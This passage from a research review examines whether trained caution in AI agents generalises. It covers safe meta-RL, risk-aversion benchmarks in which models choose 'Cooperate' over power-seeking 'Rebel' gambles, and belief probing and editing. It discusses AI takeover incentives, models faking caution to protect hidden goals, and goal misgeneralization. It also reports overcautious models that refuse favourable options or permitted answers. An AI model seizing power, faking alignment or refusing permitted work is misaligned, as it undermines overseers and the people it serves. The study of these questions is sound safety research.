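"Satisfies the limit" again means on average. The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each run and follows it throughout. If the safe policy has a margin of 1 and the candidate breaks the limit by 3, a mixture that uses the candidate a quarter of the time has an average of

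$$0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0,$$

which counts as safe, although one run in four breaks the limit. The algorithm is much more careful than this at first. If each step contributes between −1 and 1 to the safety total, and later steps count for 10% less each time, a margin of 1 lets the agent use an untested candidate in only about 5% of runs.

Three assumptions limit the guarantee to the training family. The new task must come from the same distribution as the training tasks. At least one policy must be safe on every task in the family, with a margin. The sampled training tasks must also cover the distribution well enough that a new task is almost always close to one of them. "Close" means that the rewards, safety values, starting points and effects of actions all differ by at most a small amount. This comparison requires both tasks to have the same situations and actions, so a lever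 task can't be compared with a door task.

Halving the margin at least quadruples the number of interactions needed to learn, and Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

In Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment, an agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid with unsafe regions, and the tasks differed only in how often a random move replaced the intended one. A policy that is safe at the highest noise level is safe at all lower ones, so the safe starting policy was easy to find. In ten test tasks from the training distribution, the new algorithm lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of the three methods it was compared with. All four methods started from the same safe policy and stayed within the safety limit. Ni and Kamgarpour leave changes in the task distribution to future work.

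### Learning when to ask for help

In some settings, a capable helper can serve as the safe option. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that has mastered its training tasks and then faces harder or different ones, with an expert available for the first time. At every step, a separate rule decides whether the agent or the expert acts. Each step the expert controls reduces the reward by an amount that the researchers varied from zero to the expert's average reward per step. The designer must choose the rule without access to the expert or the new tasks.

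The 19 environments included mazes, video games and a robot arm that follows instructions. Between training and test, the researchers changed details such as maze size, game difficulty or the colours of the blocks the arm had to stack. These changes affected parameters, layout or appearance, but the kind of task stayed the same. The score combined reward and fees, with no separate measure of harm.

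Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should ask an expert for help. With some, the agent asked when its action probabilities were too even, and with others, when a detector classed the situation as unfamiliar. No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them, so the signals of unfamiliarity those methods used can't have identified the right moments to ask very reliably. In many environments, the methods fell well short of a reference rule trained on the test tasks with the expert present.

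Danesh and colleagues chose how readily the agent should ask an expert for help by simulating the test within the training tasks. They trained a weaker agent on only a few of these tasks and had the fully trained agent act as the expert. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. But the simulation requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, and the researchers excluded environments where they couldn't get the weaker agent to match that level.

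Danesh and colleagues also looked at what information a good rule needs. When they trained rules directly on the test tasks, rules given the raw scene did better in 15 of 19 environments than rules given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. They take this to mean that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty.

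## Does risk aversion trained in language models hold at higher stakes?

Those safety experiments changed layouts and speed limits, but the amount at stake stayed about the same. Training often can't include the highest stakes an agent might face, because mistakes there would do too much harm. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes making AI systems averse to gambling with their own money and computing power, so that a badly behaved system would prefer a likely small payment to an uncertain attempt to seize power. The proposal faces this problem because developers can safely offer such a system only small gambles in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskAverseOOD, a benchmark that measures whether caution learned on small gambles extends to enormous ones. It partly does,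 but how far depends heavily on the model and the training method.

### The attitude that training aims at

The target is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. An agent with this attitude maximises the average of a utility function that levels off as wealth *w*, in dollars, increases:

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}.$$

If the agent starts with nothing, a gain of $100 has a utility of 0.63, a gain of $500 has a utility of 0.993, and no amount has a utility above 1. The agent takes a sure $40, with a utility of 0.33, over an even chance of $100, with an expected utility of 0.32. But it doesn't always choose the sure option, since it prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

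Like the variance penalty, this caution can persist despite any amount of evidence, but it depends on the stakes. An agent that knows a lever is good will pull it if each pull wins or loses $100, but will refuse if the amount is above about $139.

At high stakes, the right choice becomes simpler. In one test question, the safer option has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The riskier option has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000. The riskier option is worth $678,800 on average and the safer one $14,280, but a CARA agent takes the safer one because the possible loss outweighs the possible gains. Even an agent 400 times less risk-averse would make the same choice.

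### From $100 to astronomical sums

Each question in the benchmark describes a few gambles, with their prizes and probabilities, and asks the model to choose one. Training prizes go up to $100. Researchers can check their methods on medium-stakes gambles, with prizes up to $1 million. The test prizes go up to $10 million, and then to sums far larger than the world economy. The prompts for these astronomical gambles include a note that the dollars stand for correspondingly large amounts of resources. The benchmark labels the CARA agent's choice "Cooperate" and the choice with the higher average payoff "Rebel".

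Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of changing the choices of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, later reran three of them on newer models and describe the recipes:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce 1,000 worked answers, each of which calculates the CARA utilities and then names the best option.
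- Tie training does the same, but in 300 of the 1,000 questions two or three options are exactly tied for best.
- Direct preference optimisation uses 600 pairs of answers, and trains the model to favour the CARA answer over a risk-neutral one.
- Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the activations instead.

The ties address a weakness of preference training. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) proves that preference training makes a model give weight to every feature that correlates with good answers in the training data, even if the data are unlimited and contain no errors. Those correlations may not hold outside the training data. A tie shows the model options that differ in such features but are equally good, which discourages it from relying on them. The theorem applies to preference training,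 but the benchmark's tie training is a form of supervised fine-tuning.

Before training, Qwen3-8B chose Cooperate in about 2% of the astronomical gambles. The rate rose to about 70% with either supervised fine-tuning or tie training, 52% with preference optimisation and 39% with steering. So a large part of the risk aversion carried over, but even the best models took the risky option about 30% of the time. If the choices were independent, an agent with a 70% rate would have less than a 3% chance of avoiding the risky option ten times in a row.

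Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen3 models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. The caution also partly carried over to gambles over hours of computing time, lives saved, or a user's money. Steering was less dependable. An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reported that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma and better on Llama.

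Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model, whose results look much stronger. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. But its task is easier, because it only has to recognise the better of two finished answers, and guessing would be right half the time. The result suggests that a model can recognise what caution requires at high stakes long before it reliably acts that way.

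### How this differs from meta-training

The models in these experiments had already been trained on a lot of text about gambling, insurance and caution, so fine-tuning may mostly have made an existing attitude to risk more prominent. A network meta-trained from scratch on levers has no such earlier training to build on.

The gambles also come with stated probabilities, so they involve risk rather than ambiguity. The model makes one choice without collecting evidence first, so there is no prior about the options for evidence to override. The results can't show how long caution lasts within an episode, but they can show whether an attitude learned over one range of a quantity continues far beyond that range. That question also applies to meta-trained agents.

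A model may respond differently to described odds than to a record of wins and losses. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik) tested 20 language models on both kinds of gamble and found that reasoning models chose differently from conversational ones. An experimenter who wants to know how a model will treat a lever with unknown odds would need to show it the results of some pulls.

### The same recipes on newer models

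Dhoot and colleagues applied the published recipes to four newer models, and the results varied widely. The table shows how often each model chose Cooperate at astronomical stakes. The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues. Each of the other rates comes from a single training run and 200 questions.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | Tie training | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
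| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 69% | 46% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4% | 63% | 58% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 12% | 12% | 39% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 34% | 87% | 4% |

No method performed best on every model, and preference optimisation had almost no effect on three of the four newer models. Nobody could have predicted from the Qwen3-8B results alone which method would work on the next model.

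The size of the prizes doesn't explain most of these failures. With tie training, Gemma-4-31B had a Cooperate rate of 90% at medium stakes and 87% at astronomical stakes, while Qwen3.8-27B reached only 20% at medium stakes. The clearest drop was with supervised fine-tuning on Gemma-4-31B, from 59% at medium stakes to 34% at astronomical stakes. However, medium stakes already go up to 10,000 times the largest training prize, so some caution may have been lost before that point.

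Caution often transferred less well to a new form of question than to a larger prize. In one test, Dhoot and colleagues replaced the list of options with a budget and asked what percentage to put into a gamble. The median right answer for a CARA agent was 13%. After supervised fine-tuning, both Qwen models put the whole budget into the gamble in nearly every case, and neither ever gave an answer close to the CARA optimum. Before the training, about one in ten of their answers had been close to it. The fine-tuned Qwen models often answered in the template they had learned in training, and Qwen3.8-27B's answers had a median length of nine tokens, too short for any calculation. The Gemma models did better, with 52% and 30% of their answers closest to the CARA optimum.

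Dhoot and colleagues also developed an alternative, called character training, that never uses the benchmark's format in training. They wrote a "constitution", a list of first-person statements describing the model, for example as risk-averse about its own resources, and put it in the prompt of a teacher model. A student copy without the prompt answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, and they trained it to answer more as the teacher would have.

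Without training on menus of gambles, the best Gemma-4-31B student chose Cooperate in 97% of astronomical gambles. The best Qwen3.8-27B student did so in only 31%, but it averaged 95% on four kinds of reworded task, including the budget test. The prompts may explain this difference, because the menu test told models to think briefly and return only a label, while the reworded tasks let them work through the numbers. If so, the student's caution depends partly on being able to calculate before it answers.

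### Reasons to expect the attitude to generalise

Thornley and MacAskill give several reasons for cautious optimism. Thornley also co-wrote the benchmark and the follow-up by Dhoot and colleagues, so the same small group produced most of the evidence and the arguments.

One reason is that risk aversion is easy to reward accurately. A trainer can calculate which gamble has the highest CARA utility, and the answer doesn't depend on how much money the agent already has. Checking whether a million lines of code follow the user's instructions is much harder. But all the training data in the table came from this calculation, and the Cooperate rates still ranged from 4% to 87%. Accurate rewards remove one source of failure, but they don't ensure that a model extends the right rule to new cases.

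They also argue that developers don't need to instill an exact utility function, only a general tendency to prefer modest, likely gains. An agent 10,000 times less risk-averse than their example might still be affordable to pay. This makes the remaining failures look worse. A model that chooses Rebel in the question with the $890,000 prize is far from the risk aversion developers want, because it could be wrong about the right degree by a factor of 400 and still choose Cooperate.

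A simple rule like the CARA function may be more likely to extend far beyond the training data, but an even simpler rule, avoiding gambles, gives nearly the same answers at high stakes. The best Gemma-4-31B student seems to have learned something close to the simpler rule. Its Cooperate rate rose with the stakes, from 86% to 97%, but it rejected the favourable gamble in all 64 questions where a CARA agent should take it. In the budget test, it never put anything into the gamble. The student's high score at astronomical stakes therefore doesn't show that it had learned the intended attitude to risk.

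Tie training on the same model produced a better match. The model chose Cooperate in 87% of astronomical gambles and took all 64 favourable gambles. It also scored 99% on separate questions designed to catch excessive caution. So training on small gambles can teach a model roughly how cautious to be, and that degree of caution can hold at much higher stakes, at least when the questions keep the same form.

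Thornley and MacAskill also expect models to learn risk aversion quickly, perhaps before they can understand their training and fake the right answers. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* reports that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on a few hundred choices between a risky and a safe option worked mostly as if it had added a single steering vector, which supports the idea that the change can be small. But character training had little effect on the Gemma models until they had produced more than about two million tokens of answers. On Qwen3-8B, steering reached only 39%, compared with 70% for supervised fine-tuning, so a steering vector may not capture everything that fine-tuning teaches.

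Developers can test part of the generalisation directly, for instance by training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. Success would be some evidence that the caution extends further. The benchmark covers a far wider range, but across all 98 orders of magnitude only the numbers in the prompt change, and the model still reads a short description and picks a gamble. The budget test suggests that a modest change in the form of the task can matter more than an enormous change in the prize, and Thornley and MacAskill themselves point to the huge gap between large gambles and a real opportunity to take power.

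### A local change or a global one?

In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic argued that risk aversion would have to change a model's motives everywhere, and doubted that it could. Another participant replied that the change may be only local, because the proposed methods leave the rest of training nearly unchanged. Thornley accepted that many motives might stay the same, but pointed out that the caution has to work in situations very unlike those in training, and must be global in that sense.

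The rerun recipes mostly changed how models chose between gambles, without giving them a general preference for safety. Dhoot and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with statements about risk, such as a preference for government bonds over shares. Gemma-4-31B gave the risk-averse answer 51% of the time before training and 53% after tie training, even though tie training had made it very cautious about gambles.

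Character training had a much wider effect. The best student gave the risk-averse answer to 99% of the same statements. Its preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later also rose from 7% to 36%, although its constitution didn't mention this. But its caution about lives saved and about a user's money hardly changed. That may be what the constitution specified, since it limited the caution to the model's own resources.

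Other evidence suggests that attitudes to risk can carry over from one kind of task to another. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. The caution persisted under prompts meant to counter it, and it affected the models' economic forecasts. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering vectors could alter models' choices between gambles, their judgements of how risky things are, and what they wrote about risk.

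None of these experiments tests the hardest case, a model that has its own goals and behaves cautiously in training only to protect them. One critic thought it somewhat implausible that caution would generalise as assumed in such a model, and Thornley said he was not confident that it would either. The critic also worried that caution might generalise too far and make the model unwilling even to accept a deal. The Gemma-4-31B student that refused every favourable gamble shows that training can make a model too cautious, although nothing suggests that this model was hiding other goals.

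### When the model has to judge the odds itself

The benchmark gives every probability, but an agent at work usually has to estimate how likely it is to be right. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested this with models from 2024 that had no special training in risk aversion. The models answered four-option, graduate-level science questions, and the prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, which always scored 0.

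In the most extreme setting in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the best policy was to refuse every question. GPT-4o refused 7% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, a model should have answered only if it was more than 89% sure, but the same models refused 6%, 5% and 22% of the time. Their average scores on these questions were negative when penalties were high, so they would have done better by refusing everything.

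The models also refused when they should have answered, though much less often. When a right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, even a random guess gained a quarter of a point on average. The models still refused 4% to 6% of the time.

The same models chose almost perfectly when the researchers replaced the science questions with a choice about boxes. One of four boxes held a prize, and the model could open a box or decline. When opening a box could only lose points, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They reasoned about expected value in 95 of 100 sampled answers, compared with 4 of 100 for the science questions. So they could do the calculation, but rarely did it when they also had to solve a problem and judge their own confidence. Handling those steps separately improved their scores.

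The risk-aversion results may not carry over to problems like the science questions, because every gamble in the benchmark is more like the boxes. A model trained to choose Cooperate when it reads the odds might still act boldly when it has to work them out. Models can also err toward caution. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let models answer a question themselves or consult an expert for a score penalty. In one setting the penalty was so large that consulting left a score of at most −0.5 even when the expert was right, and models still sought help.

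## How can one tell a cautious prior from a cautious heuristic?

In the gambling experiments, a model that seemed suitably risk-averse at the highest stakes turned out to refuse even favourable gambles. A designer can misjudge a meta-trained agent in a similar way, because a cautious prior and a cautious heuristic can lead to the same choices on every training task.

Suppose the unknown lever in training is always red, one in ten of these levers is good, and the agent watches at most two pulls before it chooses. An agent with a 10% prior that the lever is good will pull it only if it has seen two wins. An agent that follows the rule "leave the red lever alone unless its last two pulls won" does the same, so the two earn the same reward in every training episode.

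A cautious prior and a cautious heuristic differ in how they affect decisions that never came up in training. A prior is a belief about the lever, so it should shift in proportion to the evidence and guide every decision that depends on the lever. If an experimenter could change the belief without changing anything else, all those decisions should change together. A heuristic links a cue to an action, so it gives no guidance about other decisions.

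### New choices about the same lever

An experimenter can measure the strength of a belief by varying the prize. Let a win pay *g* and a loss cost 1. An agent that gives "good" a probability of *p* expects a win with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so it should pull when

$$g > \frac{0.8-0.6p}{0.2+0.6p}.$$

With a 10% prior, the smallest prize worth pulling for is 2.85 before any evidence, 1.60 after one net win, 0.71 after two and 0.38 after three. If an agent's choices follow this sequence, it is adjusting its caution to the odds. The rule about the last two pulls ignores the size of the prize, so it can't produce these thresholds.

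| What the agent watches | Prize for a win | Agent with a 10% prior | Agent with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win, win, loss | 1 | Pulls | Refuses |
| Loss, loss, win, win | 1 | Refuses | Pulls |
| Win | 2 | Pulls | Refuses |
| Win, win | 0.5 | Refuses | Pulls |

The first two rows test whether the order of the evidence matters. After three wins and one loss, the agent with the prior pulls the lever regardless of the order, while the agent with the rule pulls only if the loss was one of the first two results. This test assumes that each training lever's chance of winning stayed fixed. If levers in training sometimes wore out, a Bayesian would give recent pulls more weight too.

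A slightly better rule, "pull after two net wins", passes the order test but fails when the prize changes. Passing any one test therefore rules out only some heuristics.

The bet against the lever, described earlier, gives a further test. The agent with the 10% prior accepts it from the start, while an agent that always takes the safe option never does. A worst-case agent also refuses at first, but if its priors range from 10% to 90%, it accepts after two net losses.

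A network can also fail these tests simply because every win in training gave a prize of 1, so it had no chance to learn what a prize of 2 means. A fairer experiment would vary the prizes in training on some other device, such as a button with known odds, and vary them on the levers only in the test.

### A belief about the wrong thing

The experimenter can also remove the surface cue by painting the unknown lever blue. If the agent pulls it without hesitation, its caution depended on the colour. That doesn't prove that it followed a simple rule, because it may believe that red levers are usually bad, respond correctly to evidence and prizes, and have learned nothing about blue levers. The evidence and prize tests show whether the caution works like a belief, and the colour test shows what the belief is about. A designer who wants caution about unfamiliar things needs good results on both.

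Some earlier reinforcement learning agents learned a cue in place of its target. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) named and formally defined this problem, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the intended one. In the best-known example, from the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the far end and often passed the coin. More varied training reduced such failures.

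*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that this fault can persist under training that approximately maximises average reward, but not under training that approximately minimises the largest expected regret. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than the best policy for the task would. In grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomly generated environments produced the fault. Training on environments chosen for high regret was more robust, although it didn't always produce the policy the theory describes.

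For example, suppose one training episode in a thousand has a blue lever. A network that always pulls blue levers loses 0.48 on average in those episodes, but only about 0.0005 per episode over all of training. Its regret on a bad blue lever is 0.6, so a regret-based method would train it on blue levers.

But the same method would also make the agent practise on good levers that it wrongly refuses, where the regret is also 0.6. On the two original levers, an agent that minimises its largest regret acts as if good and bad levers were equally common. It pulls after one net win, so the designer's cautious skew is lost. To keep the skew, the designer could let the method choose only the colour of the levers and hold the share of good ones at one in ten.

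### Learning from imaginary pulls

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, developed a test of whether a model updates as a Bayesian would. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian can't learn anything from data it has made up. After one win, an agent with a 10% prior gives the next pull a 38% chance of winning. Suppose it imagines that pull, drawing the result with those odds, and then predicts the one after it. It predicts a 58% chance if the imagined pull won and 26% if it lost, which averages

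$$0.385 \times 0.584 + 0.615 \times 0.26 = 0.385,$$

the same as before. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A network that overreacted to wins, and predicted 70% after an imagined win, would average 43%. It would have talked itself into optimism without any new evidence.

A second check is to compare how much an imagined win raises the predicted chance of winning on the next pull and on a much later one. For a steady lever, the two increases should be equal.

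Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and had the models continue the sequence. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, they left that range more often. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a task about symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models don't learn from context in a Bayesian way.

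As they acknowledge, though, long imagined sequences are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each toss will do so at least once in 22% of 25-toss sequences and 63% of 100-toss sequences. The models are also old by now.

The test has two further limits when applied to caution. A network that always predicts a 26% chance of winning passes perfectly, so the experimenter must also check that predictions respond to real evidence. The test also reveals almost nothing about the prior, because with 50 tosses the expected range is practically the same for a Bayesian who starts out neutral as for one who starts out expecting very few heads.

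### Drawing out the prior

Repeated sampling can reveal the prior if the model is Bayesian. In the lever task, an experimenter would show the model the result of one pull and ask whether the lever is good or bad. The experimenter would then pull a lever of the type the model named, show it only that new result, and ask again, repeating this for many rounds. If the model gives each answer with its posterior probability, the share of "good" answers approaches its prior probability that a lever is good. For example, a model with a 10% prior would answer "good" 31% of the time after a win and 2.7% of the time after a loss, and over many rounds 10% of its answers would be "good".

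Psychologists had used this method on people, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each for several kinds of question. In one, the model saw ten coin flips and predicted the result of 100 more, and its prediction set the odds for the next round's ten flips. The chains drifted towards coins that nearly always land on the same side, as they do with people.

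Their most relevant check tested GPT-4's causal judgements. They elicited the model's prior about how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, then used that prior to predict its answers to separate questions with different sample sizes. For proteins that switch genes on, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the elicited prior had a slightly larger typical error. The elicited prior therefore carried over to other judgements, but predicted them only a little better than the prior that treats all strengths as equally likely.

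The method's result also depends on whether the model samples its answers or gives them deterministically. A Bayesian with a 10% prior that the type is good, who always names the likelier type, says "bad" after every single pull, so the chain suggests a prior of zero. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) therefore sets out a way to identify how a model answers.

A heuristic can also produce a convincing but meaningless result. If a model answers "good" half the time after a win and never after a loss, its chain settles at 14% "good" answers. A model with a real 14% prior would answer "good" 40% of the time after a win and 4% after a loss, so the experimenter can expose the heuristic only by comparing the elicited prior with other answers. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a related check of whether the prior elicited from a language model matches the one implied by its in-context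 predictions. An agent's description of itself as cautious could fail that check.

### Comparing memories

Researchers can also look inside the network for something that works like a belief. Mikulik and colleagues compared trained networks with exact Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, in which the agent chose repeatedly between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The networks behaved almost optimally and still did well when the researchers extended the episodes to 30.

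Some of these tasks had skewed priors. In one, coins landed heads only a sixth of the time on average, and in another, one lever was usually better than the other. The networks learned these priors as well as the symmetrical ones. This is their closest result to a cautious prior, although no option in these tasks was safe.

They then compared the two agents' memories. An optimal agent needs only the number of heads and tails it has seen to predict a coin. The researchers gave both agents the same history and compressed the network's memory to as many numbers as the optimal agent needs, which preserved 88% to 97% of the variation in the network's memory. They then trained a small separate network to translate one agent's memory into the other's. A good translation has to match the other agent's memory and lead that agent to produce the right output.

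Translating the trained network's memory into the optimal agent's worked very well, but translating the optimal agent's memory into the network's sometimes produced noticeably wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the optimal agent into the same state, but may put a network into two different states. A network can therefore store the order of the flips even if it behaves as if order didn't matter.

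In the gambling tasks, the memories of untrained networks matched the optimal agent's about as closely as those of trained networks did. A large random network gives almost every history its own state, so a flexible translator can recover the number of wins even though the network doesn't use it. A readout alone therefore doesn't show that a network uses the information, so *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) keeps evidence from readouts separate from evidence that changing the internal state changes the output. It also uses an untrained transformer as a control.

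Networks that earn the same reward can also differ internally. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* repeated the comparison on more tasks, using ordinary meta-trained agents and agents that also learned to predict their next observations and rewards. Both kinds came close to the optimal reward on most tasks, but the predicting agents' memories matched the optimal agent's more closely.

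The predicting agents also did better than the ordinary ones when the task changed. In one game, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and moves between them. An agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, earns 10 for opening the other, and loses 1 for listening for a hint. After training with hints that were right 70% of the time, the agents moved to a version where hints were right 80% of the time. The predicting agents scored −15.9 on average and the ordinary ones −25.6. However, the ordinary agents had already done worse in training, so the form of their memory may not fully explain the gap.

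### Reading a belief from a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on symbols from processes with a few hidden states. An ideal observer's belief assigns a probability to each hidden state. With three states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle, and for one process the beliefs that occur form a fractal. A linear formula recovered this fractal from the network's activations. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the fractal disappeared.

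A second process provides better evidence against a simple heuristic. Several different beliefs about this process lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network represented these beliefs differently, and distances between its internal states closely followed the distances between beliefs, with an *R*² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. A rule for guessing the next symbol would not need to distinguish beliefs that differ only in their predictions for later symbols. Shai and colleagues hadn't tested whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs.

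*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to six open language models with no special training on such processes. After the models read thousands of symbols from one of 40 processes, linear readouts recovered the correct belief with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99.

### Changing the belief

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the models' activations over the last ten symbols with ones that encode the belief an observer would have after a different history. The models' predictions then moved towards those that fit the new belief. Installing a random belief didn't have that effect, so the change wasn't just a result of disturbing the network.

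They point out that the prediction for the next symbol is itself a simple function of the belief, so the edit may have worked only through that part of the belief. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions. With the levers, an edit might raise the expected chance of a win on the next pull without changing what the agent would conclude from further pulls.

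In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data from two simulated agents that respond to each other. The transformers represented beliefs about the two agents in separate parts of their activations. Replacing one of these beliefs closed about 98% of the gap to the prediction an ideal observer would make with the new belief. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the output depends on the strength of the belief. But some processes were hard to control this way.

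An edit can also change more than the experimenter intended. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model numbers drawn from a bell curve, so that it formed a belief about their average and spread. When they pushed the model's activations in a straight line from those for an average of 300 towards those for 700, its predictions at the halfway point were far too spread out. The activations for different averages lie along a curve, and following that curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value. A similar edit might make a lever agent bolder by changing some belief other than the intended one.

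These experiments measured predictions and didn't include a choice between a safe option and a risky one, but the levers suggest an equivalent test for a cautious agent. The experimenter lets the agent watch one win, then replaces its memory with the one it would have after two. If the edit changes a belief, the smallest prize for which the agent will pull the lever should fall from 1.60 to 0.71. The agent should also stop accepting the bet against the lever, and one further loss should return it to where it was before the edit. If the agent pulls the lever but still accepts the opposite bet, the edit has probably changed only the mechanism that selects the action.

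### When the belief doesn't reach the action

An agent may represent a belief accurately and then act on something else. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and tried to go that way anyway.

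They also measured how much expected value the model's action loses compared with the best action under the belief they read from its activations. This loss averaged 0.47 before the model reasoned and 0.27 afterwards, although their readout of the model's position became less precise. Better agreement between belief and action therefore didn't require a more precise belief. These figures depend on estimating both the belief from the model's activations and the values from its choices.

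The same measure would reveal a mixture of prior and heuristic. Suppose an agent refuses a lever that, according to its memory, has a 64% chance of being good. With the usual payoffs, it gives up about 0.17 in expected payoff, and its belief can't explain the refusal. Something else, such as a learned habit of taking the safe lever, must have added to its caution.

Okcu and colleagues then tried to control the model's actions. When they added a vector associated with a particular action to the model's activations, it chose that action in 3.6% of cases, and a random vector of the same size worked equally well. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected 20.8% of choices at the best layer. Inserting a sentence stating that another action was correct changed the choice in 62.5% of cases even when the model was already at least 95% committed.

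They caution that failed edits don't prove that the model makes no use of the information. The vector also targeted the action directly, so the experiment gives little evidence of what would happen if someone changed the model's belief about the grid. It does show that how easily information can be read from a network is a poor guide to how much that information controls the network's behavior.

### Levers again, or doors?

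A match on the training tasks is also weak evidence of a match on other tasks. Mikulik and colleagues tested their networks only on tasks from the training distribution, apart from the longer episodes. A network could pass every behavioural and internal test on tasks with levers and still have no belief about tasks with doors.

A readout fitted on levers may not work on doors. Balcells and colleagues trained a readout for one process and used it on others from the same family. It worked well for similar processes and poorly for dissimilar ones. If a lever readout failed on doors, the network might have no belief about doors, or it might store its belief about them differently.

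The behavioural tests are easier to repeat. Suppose an agent refuses to open an unfamiliar door. If it has fallen back on a fixed safe output, it will probably refuse whatever the prize. An agent that believes the door may be dangerous should open it for a large enough prize, and require a smaller one after seeing it opened without harm. How quickly the required prize falls would also show how much weight the agent gives each harmless opening.

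### A matter of degree

A critic could object that enough heuristics amount to a prior. With up to 20 watched pulls, the number of net wins lies between −20 and 20. A list of the right action for each of these 41 numbers contains no probabilities, yet it reproduces the Bayes-optimal choice exactly.

The list grows quickly once the agent has to make other decisions. With ten possible prizes and bets both for and against the lever, it needs 820 entries. An agent with a belief needs only the probability that the lever is good and one way of comparing payoffs. Training could therefore leave out a large block of these cases, such as every bet against the lever with a prize above 1. If the network still chooses correctly in those cases, it has learned something that functions as a belief, whatever its internal form.

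Most real networks will probably get some of the block right. Balcells and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five symbols, though its inner layers usually held enough information for better predictions than its output gave. Such a model is neither an ideal Bayesian nor a simple rule-follower. For a designer, the share of new decisions that a single belief predicts correctly is more useful than classifying the model as one or the other, because that share shows where the caution is likely to fail.

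## How should an experiment test whether caution survives on unseen kinds of task?

None of the experiments described so far is a decisive test. The safety-limit experiments used only hazards familiar from training, the gambling experiments gave the model the odds, and the tests on new games didn't penalise failure. A better experiment would train agents that differ only in how dangerous unfamiliar options were during training, then test them on kinds of task that none of them has trained on. It should start with small networks trained from scratch, because the experimenter then controls all of their training.

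### Three agents from two sets of networks

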